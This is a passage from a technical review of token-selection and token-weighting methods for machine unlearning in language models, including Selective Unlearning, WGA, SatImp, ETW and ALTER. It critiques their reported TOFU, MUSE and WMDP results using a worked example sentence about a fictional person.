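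A person who asks a company to delete their data presumably does not want the forget set sent to another company's model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues cite the right to be forgotten in European and Canadian law as a reason for their work. They masked the email address in their printed example "to avoid privacy issues", although they had used ChatGPT to annotate the same text. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT's public web page and do not discuss privacy. The authors described in TOFU are fictional, so that experiment exposed nobody, but using the same procedure on a real request would expose the details that the person wants removed. The same objection applies to sending out copyrighted books and instructions for causing harm. Human annotators also have to read the material, but a company can at least choose them and bind them to secrecy.

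Several methods avoid the transfer because they run on the developer's own machines. Online selection needs only the model that is about to unlearn, and spaCy, DistilBERT and attribute matching are small programs. The single-phrase labels that Koh and colleagues tried came from a model they controlled, which had already been trained on the forget set. A developer could run a larger model locally with the ChatGPT instructions from TIF, but would have to check its labels against a human-labeled sample before relying on them.

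## Comparing a model that has seen the text with one that has not

People, taggers and language models all mark a token by what it means. Another approach is to compare two models' predictions, as in the table for the Velling sentence. If a model trained on the text predicts a token far better than a model that never saw the text, the token probably carries something the first model learned from the text. Wan and colleagues based a method called Selective Unlearning (SU) on this comparison. Other researchers had already compared models in similar ways, but not to choose target tokens.

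### Earlier comparisons of models

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes an attempt to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. The researchers trained a copy of the model further on the books and called it the reinforced model. Both models complete "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" with "Ron" or "Hermione", but the reinforced model gives these names even higher logits. The researchers used the rise to estimate "generic" predictions, like those of a model that doesn't know the books:

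$$g_k = b_k - \alpha\,\max(0,\; r_k - b_k)$$

Here $b_k$ and $r_k$ are the logits of token $k$ in the original and the reinforced model, $g_k$ is the corrected logit, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the logit for "Ron" were 8 in the original model and 10 in the reinforced one, the corrected logit would be 4 with an $\alpha$ of 2. A logit that had not risen would stay the same. The method corrects the predictions at every position without sorting tokens into targets and ordinary ones.

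Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, compared models to decide which tokens a model should learn from. They trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, and used it to score each token of a much larger collection of web pages by its excess loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(x_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss of the model in training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the loss of the reference model. A high excess loss means that the reference model predicts the token much better than the model in training does, so the token is probably worth learning. When a model with 1.1 billion parameters learned only from the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on every token.

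### The selection rule

Wan and colleagues name *Rho-1* as their inspiration. They train two auxiliary models on different parts of the data and select a token if the models' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

$$S(x_t) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \left|\,p_1(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - p_2(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\right| > \gamma$$

and $S(x_t)=0$ otherwise. In the most natural version, the model behind $p_1$ trains on all the data and the model behind $p_2$ only on the retain set. SU then applies gradient ascent to the selected tokens and ordinary training to the retain set. Without the selection, this would be gradient difference, which makes gradient difference the fairest method to compare it with.

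In the Velling sentence, the probabilities differ by 0.89 for "Tallinn", 0.83 for "1961", 0.34 for the second "in" and 0.01 for every other token. A threshold of 0.5 selects "Tallinn" and "1961", which is the ideal answer. A threshold of 0.3 adds the second "in". The rule would select nothing at 0.9, the value Wan and colleagues chose for TOFU, although the original model recites both facts.

A difference in probability can also miss a leak that a difference in loss would catch. Suppose the model trained on everything gives the token for a phone number's first digits a probability of 0.30, and the retain-only model gives it 0.001. The difference in probability is about 0.30, so any higher threshold would exclude the token. The difference in loss is 5.7, larger than for "Tallinn". The token should be a target, because someone who asked the question several times would often get the right digits.

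Wan and colleagues also tried two other pairings of training data:

| Model 1 trains on | Model 2 trains on | SU selects a token if the difference is |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Retain set | above the threshold |
| Retain set | Forget set | above the threshold |
| Full data | Forget set | below the threshold |

The last pairing is hard to justify. The reasoning seems to be that if both models assign a token similar probabilities, the knowledge must come from the forget set, which both have seen. But any two models trained on English also assign similar probabilities to "was" and "born", so even a low threshold would select all nine tokens of the Velling sentence. Raising the threshold makes the selection less strict, and at 0.9 it includes almost every token, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Yet this pairing with a threshold of 0.9 gave the best TOFU result for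 the version of SU that uses language models as auxiliaries. The paper mentions comparing either "prediction scores or logits", so the experiment may have used logits, which can differ by more than 1, instead of the probabilities in the printed formula.

### The window around each selected token

To remove the whole phrase around a fact, Wan and colleagues compute SU's forget loss on a window of five tokens, the selected token and two neighbours on each side. They say that preliminary experiments supported this. The window makes sense for names split into several tokens. If a model splits "Tallinn" into "Tall" and "inn", both auxiliary models can probably guess "inn" after "born in Tall", so only "Tall" shows a large difference between them.

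The paper's pseudocode does something different. It goes through the text from left to right and keeps a list of positions. At a selected token, it adds all five positions in the window to the list. At an unselected token, it removes that token's position if it is on the list. The two tokens before a selected token stay on the list because the loop has already passed them, but the loop then removes the two tokens after it. In the example, "born" and "in" would stay on the list, but "inn" would be removed.

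| Token | Difference | Selected at 0.5 | Selected at 0.3 | In the window, as described | Times listed by the pseudocode (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.01 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Velling | 0.01 | no | no | no | 0 |
| was | 0.01 | no | no | no | 0 |
| born | 0.01 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| in | 0.01 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Tallinn | 0.89 | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| in | 0.34 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
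| 1961 | 0.83 | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| . | 0.01 | no | no | yes | 0 |

The window described in the prose covers the same six tokens at either threshold, so four of the seven ordinary tokens return to the forget loss. The pseudocode leaves out the full stop and includes a tenth position, which doesn't exist in this sentence. It also lists "Tallinn" and "1961" twice, because each lies in the other's window, so the loss counts them twice.

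The EMNLP proceedings version, published in November 2025, has the same pseudocode as the earlier preprint. A diagram in the paper shows a slightly different procedure, which unmasks the labels in the window and masks the label of an unselected token. A label can't be unmasked twice, so this would avoid the double counting. But if the program handles the tokens in order, it would still mask the neighbours to the right of a selected token. A developer can get the window described in the paper's text by making all the selections first and then adding the neighbours.

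### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Wan and colleagues tested SU on forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors and on the news half of MUSE. For some auxiliaries, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, for ten passes over the data. For others, they trained n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. The sequences were three words long on TOFU and five on the news articles.

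The comparison used six baselines. GA is gradient ascent, GD is a retain loss, and KL is a term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. On MUSE, "verbatim" measures how closely the model reproduces a forget article when given its opening, and "knowledge" measures its answers to questions about the articles. The truth scores on TOFU are higher when the model prefers correct answers to wrong ones.

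| Method | MUSE forget, verbatim ↓ | MUSE forget, knowledge ↓ | MUSE retain, knowledge ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GA + KL | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO + KL | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| NPO + GD | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GA + GD (gradient difference) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| SU, n-gram auxiliaries | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
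| SU, Mistral auxiliaries | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Three baselines preserved more knowledge of the retained news articles than either version of SU, although Wan and colleagues claim that both versions outperform the baselines. Those three scored 0.25, 0.26 and 0.30, but they also kept more than half of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Among the methods that brought that knowledge close to zero, SU preserved the most knowledge of the retained articles, but only by a little. It scored 0.19 to 0.20, against 0.17 for gradient difference and 0.55 for the original model. Selecting tokens therefore preserved between 5% and 8% of the retained knowledge that gradient difference destroyed.

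The same methods had these scores on TOFU:

| Method | TOFU retain, truth ↑ | TOFU real world, truth ↑ | TOFU real authors, truth ↑ | TOFU forget, ROUGE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| GA | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| GA + KL | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| NPO + KL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| NPO + GD | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
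| GA + GD (gradient difference) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| SU, n-gram auxiliaries | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| SU, Mistral auxiliaries | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

SU's clearest gain is on the remaining TOFU authors, where its two versions scored 0.44 and 0.48, close to the original model's 0.46, while gradient difference scored 0.39. NPO with a retain loss also reached 0.48, beating the n-gram version of SU, and forgot almost as completely, so the claim that SU attains the highest retain utility on TOFU is too strong. On questions about the real world and real authors, gradient difference beat both versions of SU with scores of 0.73 and 0.75, far above the original model's 0.55. The paper treats higher scores as better throughout, but unlearning should leave this knowledge unchanged, so a bigger rise isn't obviously better.

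A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 on the news articles could also come from tuning. Wan and colleagues tried different pairings and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, plus 0.9 on TOFU, and compared the settings by performance on the retain set. They don't mention using separate data to choose the settings or repeating runs. Yüce and colleagues later compared eight token-weighting methods on TOFU, and the n-gram version of SU came fourth while the language-model version came last.

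The evidence on general ability is weaker still. After the models unlearned the news articles, Wan and colleagues tested four of them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Gradient ascent scored 0.00, gradient difference 0.21, SU with Mistral auxiliaries 0.19 and SU with n-gram auxiliaries 0.26. Wan and colleagues present the last score as the best preservation of utility. But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25, and none of these models did clearly better.

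A model can score low on the forget set by producing nonsense. When asked for the full name of the author born in Taipei, the model unlearned using SU with n-gram auxiliaries produced a long run of the letter "s", and the one unlearned using SU with Mistral auxiliaries produced Cyrillic characters. Both answers count as successful forgetting under ROUGE, although a retrained model would have answered fluently with a wrong name. SU uses plain gradient ascent, and the window applies it to ordinary words too, which probably explains the nonsense.

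On questions outside the forget set, the same models wrote fluent and mostly correct answers about the Eiffel Tower, George Orwell and the remaining fictitious authors. One example of preserved knowledge is less convincing. Asked where UK banks would be able to borrow money instead of the open market, SU answered that the Bank of England would hold 100% of their deposits. The correct answer is the Bank of England, so SU named the right institution but did not say that banks could borrow from it.

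### What the auxiliary models cost

Fine-tuning two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute for a step that only produces labels. Wan and colleagues list this extra training as a limitation, though the auxiliaries don't add to the compute needed to run the finished model. A large retain-only auxiliary can also make unlearning unnecessary. On TOFU, unlearning tries to imitate a model trained only on the retain set, so a developer with the resources to train one as capable as the original could deploy it instead. The comparison is therefore most useful when the auxiliaries take much less compute to train than the original model.

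The developer could also skip training one of the two auxiliary models, because the model about to unlearn has already seen all the data and can replace the full-data auxiliary. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they compared the model in training directly with the reference model. *ssToken* (2025), a paper on token selection in fine-tuning, praises the gains from reference models but calls for more practical and flexible approaches.

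The n-gram auxiliaries for SU are small. The one that counts the full data takes about 20 megabytes of memory, the retain-only one about 19 and the forget-only one about 4. Counting is enough because selecting tokens only requires knowing which word sequences occur in the forget set and not in the retain set.

Such a short context produces odd selections, though. A three-word model predicts "Tallinn" from "born in" alone. If "born in" occurs 100 times in the full data and "Tallinn" follows it once, the full-data model gives "Tallinn" a probability of 0.01 and the retain-only model gives it about zero, so the rule misses the city. But "Tallinn in" might occur only in this answer. The full-data model would then give "1961" a probability of 1 after it, while the retain-only model would have no counts to predict from, so "1961" passes the threshold. The second "in" also passes, because "in Tallinn"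 is just as rare. The window around that "in" then adds "Tallinn" to the selection. With n-gram auxiliaries, the window may thus correct selection errors, but it also selects extra ordinary tokens.

### When no clean retain-only model exists

TOFU makes the comparison easy because researchers know exactly which texts mention each author, which they don't know for real training data. If one retained web page also gives Mara Velling's birthplace, the retain-only model can predict "Tallinn" too, so the difference between the two models' predictions shrinks and SU treats the city as ordinary. That would be right if the aim is to remove only what the model learned from the forget set, but wrong if she has asked for her birthplace to be deleted.

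The reinforced model in *Who's Harry Potter?* avoids the need for a clean model. It only requires further training on the forget set, which the developer already has. The comparison is weaker when the original model has already memorized the text. If further training raised the probability of every token in the Velling sentence to 0.99, "Tallinn" would rise by 0.09 and "was" by 0.04, whereas the differences with a retain-only model were 0.89 and 0.01. *Who's Harry Potter?* also reports that the reinforced model did not always give generic predictions.

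Another option is a substitute model that was not trained on the forget set, even if its training data differ in other ways. TIF uses DistilBERT this way. For news articles, the substitute could be an older model whose training ended before publication. It could also be an n-gram model built from any collection of similar texts that excludes the forget set. The substitute still needs enough training on the general subject. A model with no training on medical writing will assign low probability to every technical term in a patient's record, and the rule will mark common medical vocabulary along with the patient's details.

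## Using the model's own confidence in each token

The model being unlearned assigns a probability to every token in the forget set, so a developer can compute token weights from these probabilities without labels or a second model. SeUL's online selection computed the weights with a probability cut-off. Later methods use a continuous formula instead and recompute the weights at every training step, so the weights change as the model forgets.

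In their work on SatImp, Yang and colleagues separate two purposes of the weighting formulas. Saturation lowers a token's weight as the model forgets it, so that training doesn't keep suppressing it afterward. Importance raises the weight of the tokens that carry the knowledge to be unlearned.

The two purposes, saturation and importance, can require opposite weights on the same token. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.2, it may already have forgotten the token, in which case weighting for saturation would give it a low weight. But the token may also be a specific fact that is hard to guess, in which case weighting for importance would give it a higher weight. The probability alone doesn't show which case it is.

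### Weighted gradient ascent

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues proposed, is the simplest saturation method. It counteracts the factor $1/p$ in gradient ascent, which grows as a token's probability $p$ falls. To do so, it multiplies the token's forget loss by

$$w = p^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting. If $\alpha$ is 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. If $\alpha$ is 1, the weight exactly cancels the factor $1/p$:

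$$p\,\nabla_\theta \log p = p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

This holds if the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, and WGA lowers it in proportion to $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$. As the probability of "was" drops from 0.95 to 0.5 and then to 0.02, the push under gradient ascent keeps rising toward 1, while under WGA with $\alpha = 1$ it goes from 0.05 to 0.25 and then to 0.02. Wang and colleagues repeated their gradient measurements with WGA and found that the harm to other data was now much smaller than the effect on the forget set. They compare the mechanism to early stopping.

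WGA doesn't protect ordinary tokens. In the example, the push on "was" grows fivefold before it shrinks, and only a retain loss can keep the word's probability from falling in the meantime. When Yang and colleagues ran WGA without a retain loss on 5% and 10% of the TOFU authors, extraction strength on the retain set fell to zero for both models they tested, and their own method, SatImp, did no better.

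Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, derive another saturation method from NPO. NPO's brake compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. CALIBURN replaces the copy's probability with $1-p$ and applies the brake to each token separately, which gives the weight

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is $p$, the same as WGA with $\alpha = 1$. The developer no longer has to keep a second copy of the model in memory. However, CALIBURN weights tokens almost equally at the start of unlearning. With $\beta = 2$, all nine tokens of the Velling sentence get weights between 1.94 and 2.00.

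### Importance from labels, then from low probability

Yang and colleagues first tested importance with their hand labels, giving key tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3. Then they looked for a pattern that could replace the labels. They ranked the tokens of each answer from most to least probable and divided each key token's rank by the length of the answer. In the Velling sentence, "1961" ranks ninth of nine and scores 1, and "Tallinn" ranks eighth and scores 0.89. The key tokens in TOFU tend to score high, which means they are usually among the tokens the model finds least probable.

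Part of this pattern may come from the training. Yang and colleagues collected the ranks throughout unlearning, when the model was already losing the forget set, and the importance weights make unlearning strongest on the key tokens. Koh and colleagues found a more modest result for low probability, an AUC of 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

On this basis, Yang and colleagues define one simple formula for each purpose:

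$$w_{\text{SimSat}} = p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{SimImp}} = (1-p)^{\beta}$$

SimSat is the same formula as WGA. SimImp gives the most weight to the tokens that the model finds least likely. SatImp multiplies the two, with a separate exponent for each:

$$w_{\text{SatImp}} = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$$

The product is zero at $p = 0$ and at $p = 1$, so its peak lies somewhere between. To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

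$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[\beta_1\log p+\beta_2\log(1-p)\Big] = \frac{\beta_1}{p}-\frac{\beta_2}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^{*} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}$$

The derivative is positive below $p^{*}$ and negative above it, so this is a maximum. Yang and colleagues use $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ on TOFU, which puts the peak at $5/6$, or about 0.83. Koh and colleagues give the same peak, but the formula in their table of methods has an extra exponent, $p^{\alpha}(1-p^{\alpha})$, which would move the peak to 0.87. Implementations of SatImp should use the original formula.

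The table below gives the weights for the Velling sentence before any unlearning. Its last two rows give the combined share of "Tallinn" and "1961", first in the weights and then in the push on the logits, which is the weight times $1-p$.

| Token | Probability | WGA or SimSat, exponent 1 | SimImp, exponent 1 | SatImp, exponents 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
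| Velling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.039 |
| born | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.026 |
| in | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| Tallinn | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.059 |
| in | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.044 |
| 1961 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.067 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Targets' share of the weight | – | 21% | 53% | 41% |
| Targets' share of the push | – | 51% | 78% | 69% |

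WGA gives the two target tokens the lowest weights in the sentence. They still receive 51% of the push in its first step, against 53% under plain gradient ascent, because the factor $1-p$ is larger for improbable tokens whatever their weight. SatImp gives the two targets the highest weights, but the second "in" comes third, with two thirds of the weight of "1961".

SatImp's weights are also small, at most 0.067, whereas gradient ascent gives every token a weight of 1. The retain loss has the same strength in both, so SatImp weakens the forgetting by a factor of at least 15 relative to the retain loss, in addition to dividing the weight differently among tokens.

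### Saturation against importance on TOFU

Yang and colleagues tested the formulas on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B with a retain loss, first on the retain set, where it should be high, and then on the forget set, where it should be low. The original model scored about 0.85 on both.

| Token weights | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
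|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every token | 0.528 / 0.138 | 0.364 / 0.000 | 0.263 / 0.000 |
| 1 for hand-labelled key tokens, 0 for others | 0.621 / 0.136 | 0.352 / 0.000 | 0.308 / 0.000 |
| SimImp, exponent 1 | 0.511 / 0.222 | 0.314 / 0.000 | 0.226 / 0.000 |
| WGA, exponent 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.665 / 0.000 | 0.647 / 0.003 |
| WGA, exponent 2 | 0.805 / 0.068 | 0.663 / 0.001 | 0.673 / 0.002 |
| SatImp, exponents 5 and 1 | 0.803 / 0.058 | 0.688 / 0.003 | 0.667 / 0.015 |

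On this evidence, stopping in time matters far more than choosing the right tokens. Hand labels raised the retained score from 0.53 to 0.62 on the smallest task and hardly changed it on the 5% task. WGA, which used no labels, scored 0.76 and 0.67 on the same tasks. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of labels, because gradient ascent keeps raising the loss on the key tokens long after the model has forgotten them.

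Labelling key tokens helps a little when the loss already limits unlearning. On the 5% task, using NPO with a retain loss, Yang and colleagues compared equal token weights with weights of 0.8 on key tokens and 0.2 on the others. The unequal weights lowered the forget score from 0.20 to 0.16, while the retain score stayed at 0.68 to 0.69. Yang and colleagues also classify NPO as a saturation method, because in their plots it gives large weights to texts that still have high probability under the model. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Wang and colleagues that NPO concentrates on key tokens.

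Yang and colleagues write in the SatImp paper that saturation retains notably more than importance, while importance forgets more completely. Their table combining the two methods appears to contradict this for both models. Importance has the higher retain score on Phi-1.5 (0.166 versus 0.128 for saturation) and on Llama-2-7B (0.408 versus 0.386). Saturation has the lower forget score on both, which indicates more complete forgetting.

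The two statements seem to describe different settings. The importance scores in that table exactly match the appendix scores for gradient ascent on the 1% task without a retain loss. The claim in the text fits the experiments with a retain loss, at least on the 5% and 10% tasks, where importance forgot everything and retained less than half as much as saturation. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so this explanation rests on the matching scores. Even without a retain loss, the ranking depends on the formula and the model. SimImp retained more than SimSat on Phi-1.5 (0.16 against 0.12), but less on Llama-2-7B (0.32 against 0.48). Most developers will use a retain loss, and saturation clearly performs better with one.

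### Does SatImp improve on WGA?

Yang and colleagues report that SatImp retains more than every competitor on TOFU. Its retain score was higher than WGA's in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.005 to 0.043. WGA had the lower forget score in five of the six.

The comparison between SatImp and WGA on Llama-2-7B depends on an inconsistent setting. The appendix gives WGA's exponent as 2, which matches the Phi-1.5 scores, but the main comparison uses the Llama-2-7B scores for an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, WGA beats SatImp on both scores on the 10% task and ties it on retention on the 1% task. SatImp keeps its retention lead only on the 5% task.

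Differences of this size may not mean much. WGA with an exponent of 0.01 is almost the same method as gradient difference, yet the two scored 0.44 and 0.48 on the retain set of the 1% task, and 0.28 and 0.21 on the 5% task. The strength of the forget loss also matters, since gradient difference scored 0.36 on the 5% task when all its weights were cut to 0.5. SatImp's small weights could therefore account for some of its retention, and a WGA run with an equally weak forget loss would be a useful control.

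Both methods also forget more than a retrained model would, which is another reason for caution. After SatImp removed 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, TOFU's forget quality was about $10^{-18}$, no better than before unlearning, so the test still easily distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one. Yang and colleagues regard this score as less meaningful because their goal is to remove the knowledge, not to imitate retraining. That goal is defensible for hazardous knowledge, but if a model behaves unusually whenever a private person's name comes up, it may reveal that someone asked for a deletion.

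They also ran SatImp on WMDP, where its results depended on the settings, and found that continuous weights worked better than hard selection.

### Entropy in place of confidence

Koh and colleagues presented entropy-guided token weighting (ETW) at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in July 2026. They argue that the probability of the correct token leaves out useful information. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at two positions. At one, the remaining 0.4 goes to a single synonym, while at the other it is spread over hundreds of names. The second position is more likely to hold a fact, because many different answers would fit.

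Entropy measures this spread. Over a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, the entropy of the model's prediction at position $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} p(v\mid y_{<i},x)\,\log p(v\mid y_{<i},x)$$

It is zero if the model is certain and high if many tokens are about equally likely. ETW divides each entropy by the total for the answer and multiplies by the number of tokens $n$:

$$w_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

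The weights always add up to $n$, as they would if every token had a weight of 1, so ETW redistributes the forgetting among tokens without changing its overall size. The program divides the logits by a temperature before computing the entropies, and a higher temperature makes the distribution flatter.

For the Velling sentence, the entropies depend on where the leftover probability goes. Assume that it is spread evenly over 20 cities for "Tallinn" and over 50 years for "1961", and that it all goes to one alternative at every other position. With a temperature of 1, this gives:

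| Token | Entropy of the model's prediction | ETW weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Velling | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| born | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| in | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Tallinn | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| in | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 1961 | 1.01 | 3.53 |
| . | 0.06 | 0.20 |

ETW gives the two targets, "Tallinn" and "1961", 64% of the weight, compared with 41% under SatImp. If each target had only one alternative, their share would drop to 44%, so most of ETW's advantage comes from the spread of probability over several alternatives.

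On the hand labels for TOFU, ETW's AUC was at least 0.72, and at least 0.06 higher than every other rule tested. WGA was no better than guessing. In one example, ETW put the most weight on "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of "Waiter" and "Optometrist". The later pieces are easy to predict from the first, and the model can't write the word without getting the first piece right.

Koh and colleagues then tested unlearning on three sizes of Llama. They report forget quality as a negative base-10 logarithm, so values below 1.3 pass the usual 0.05 test. Utility loss is the percentage drop in TOFU's combined score for general usefulness. The table shows results for the 10% task.

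| Method | 1B: forget quality ↓ | 1B: utility loss ↓ | 3B: forget quality ↓ | 3B: utility loss ↓ | 7B: forget quality ↓ | 7B: utility loss ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, equal weights | 2.64 | 4.3% | 4.74 | 4.4% | 6.17 | 1.3% |
| NPO | 1.03 | 6.6% | 1.11 | 4.3% | 0.33 | 6.3% |
| WGA | 2.31 | 5.4% | 6.51 | 2.6% | 7.22 | 1.7% |
| SatImp | 2.87 | 5.3% | 8.96 | 3.2% | 4.16 | 2.5% |
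| ETW | 0.49 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 3.7% | 2.00 | 1.8% |

Only NPO and ETW passed the test on the two smaller models, and ETW lost less utility than NPO on both. On the 7B model, NPO passed and ETW failed, but NPO lost over three times as much utility as ETW. The ranking of WGA and SatImp changes with model size, which suggests that neither is generally better.

These scores come from each method's best setting, which Koh and colleagues chose by multiplying the two numbers in the table and taking the lowest product. This criterion can favor a method that fails to forget. On the 7B model, the spaCy mask for named entities had the lowest product of all because it slightly improved the model's utility, which made the product negative, but its forget quality of 5.67 was far from passing.

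A more direct test measured the probability of the key tokens after unlearning. In the 1B model, their average probability on the 10% task was 0.957 before unlearning, compared with 0.415 in a model trained without the forget set. ETW lowered it to 0.415, WGA to 0.422 and SatImp to 0.499. Across the three task sizes, ETW differed from the retrained model by 3.3% on average, and WGA and SatImp each by 18%. The retrained model's 0.415 is high for tokens that are supposed to hold private facts, perhaps because many of them are later pieces of words or content words that anyone could guess from the question.

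The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Koh and colleagues tuned each method until a three-billion-parameter model scored about 35% on MMLU, down from 45%, and then compared accuracy on WMDP. Biology accuracy fell from 53.0% to 36.5% with both ETW and the entity mask, and to 39.8% with equal weights. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 35.8% to 29.8% with both ETW and equal weights, and to 28.6% with the entity mask. Entropy therefore gave no advantage over the entity mask, a much cruder way to choose tokens.

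ETW has no saturation. If unlearning drives "Tallinn" from 0.90 to 0.05 and the rest of the probability stays spread over 20 cities, the entropy rises from 0.62 to 3.04. The weight then tends to grow along with gradient ascent's push on the token. Normalization limits this only by keeping the sum of the weights at $n$. The developer has to stop the forgetting with other settings, mainly the temperature. Large forget sets needed a higher temperature, which makes the push gentler, and small sets needed a lower one.

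### ALTER and the position of the entropy

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use entropy in *ALTER*. They write that high-entropy tokens are mostly structural words such as "however" and "therefore", while low-entropy tokens carry knowledge. This is the opposite of what Koh and colleagues found.

The most likely explanation is that the two papers assign the same entropy value to different tokens. ETW uses the entropy of the prediction the model makes just before the token appears. ALTER defines the entropy of "an input token" and computes it from the model's output logits at that token's position, which predict the next token. ALTER's entropy would then measure how uncertain the model is about the token that follows.

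In the table for ETW, this moves every entropy up by one row. The 0.62 that ETW assigns to "Tallinn" goes to the "in" before it, and the 1.01 for "1961" goes to the second "in". Many words can follow "in" or "however", so such words have high entropy by this measure. Under this reading, the papers agree about how language behaves and differ only in which token they assign each entropy to.

ALTER also uses the entropy to decide which parts of the network process a token, but the entropy can't be calculated until the network has produced its output. ALTER must therefore either run an extra pass or use the entropy from the previous step, which would be the same quantity ETW uses. Chen and colleagues do not explain which it does.

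ALTER uses the entropies to route updates, not to weight a loss. It builds on LoRA, a way of adapting a model without changing its original weights $W_0$. LoRA trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and adds their product to $W_0$. ALTER trains one shared $A$ and several versions of $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \Big(B_r + \sum_{d}\omega_d B_d\Big)A$$

Each $B_d$ handles one subject to forget and has a strength $\omega_d$, while $B_r$ handles what the model should retain. Tokens with high entropy update only $A$. Tokens with low entropy update the $B$ matrices through a forget loss that lowers the probability of the original token and raises the probability of the next most likely token.

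The paper first draws the line between high and low at an entropy of 2.0. All nine entropies in the Velling example are below that, so ALTER would treat the whole sentence, including "was" and "born", as knowledge to forget. The actual routing uses a variant called Tsallis entropy, with a cut-off of 1.2:

$$S_q = \frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1-\sum_{v} p_v^{\,q}\Big)$$

The parameter $q$ sets how much the rare alternatives count. If $q$ is 2, $S_q$ is always below 1, so no token could pass the cut-off of 1.2. The cut-off only works for a smaller $q$.

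To measure how much entropy adds, Chen and colleagues also tested one $A$ and several $B$ matrices without it. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary LoRA, with one $A$ and one $B$, lowered WMDP accuracy from 71.2% to 28.7% on biology and from 45.3% to 32.1% on cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. But it also cut MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 39.6%. With several $B$ matrices, the three scores were 25.7%, 28.8% and 55.3%, so the main benefit was on MMLU. Adding entropy changed them to 24.4%, 25.6% and 57.8%. Part of the 2.5-point gain on MMLU may come from ALTER's other changes, such as the new forget loss.

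### A harmless rare word and a perfectly memorized secret

SimImp, SatImp and ETW all assume that the tokens to forget are the ones that are hard for the model to predict. Cases where this assumption fails are easy to construct.

Suppose the answer were "Mara Velling was born in rainy Tallinn in 1961", and the model gave "rainy" a probability of 0.30. Nobody asked to have that word removed, but SimImp gives it a weight of 0.70, nearly five times that of "1961". If the remaining probability is spread evenly over 50 other words, the entropy of the prediction is 3.35, and ETW gives "rainy" 57% of the weight in the sentence. ETW's weights must add up to the number of tokens, so the weight of "Tallinn" falls from 2.19 to 1.05. SatImp handles this case well, giving "rainy" a weight of only 0.002.

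But SatImp would also ignore the half-memorized phone number from the earlier comparison of models, because its first digits had the same probability as the adjective, 0.30. No function of $p$ alone can distinguish the two, and the spread doesn't help either, since many numbers and many adjectives would fit.

A secret that the model has memorized perfectly is the more serious problem, because it is the most likely to leak. Let the probability of "Tallinn" be 0.999 instead of 0.90, and compare it with "was" at 0.95:

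| Token | Probability | WGA weight | SimImp weight | SatImp weight | Entropy |
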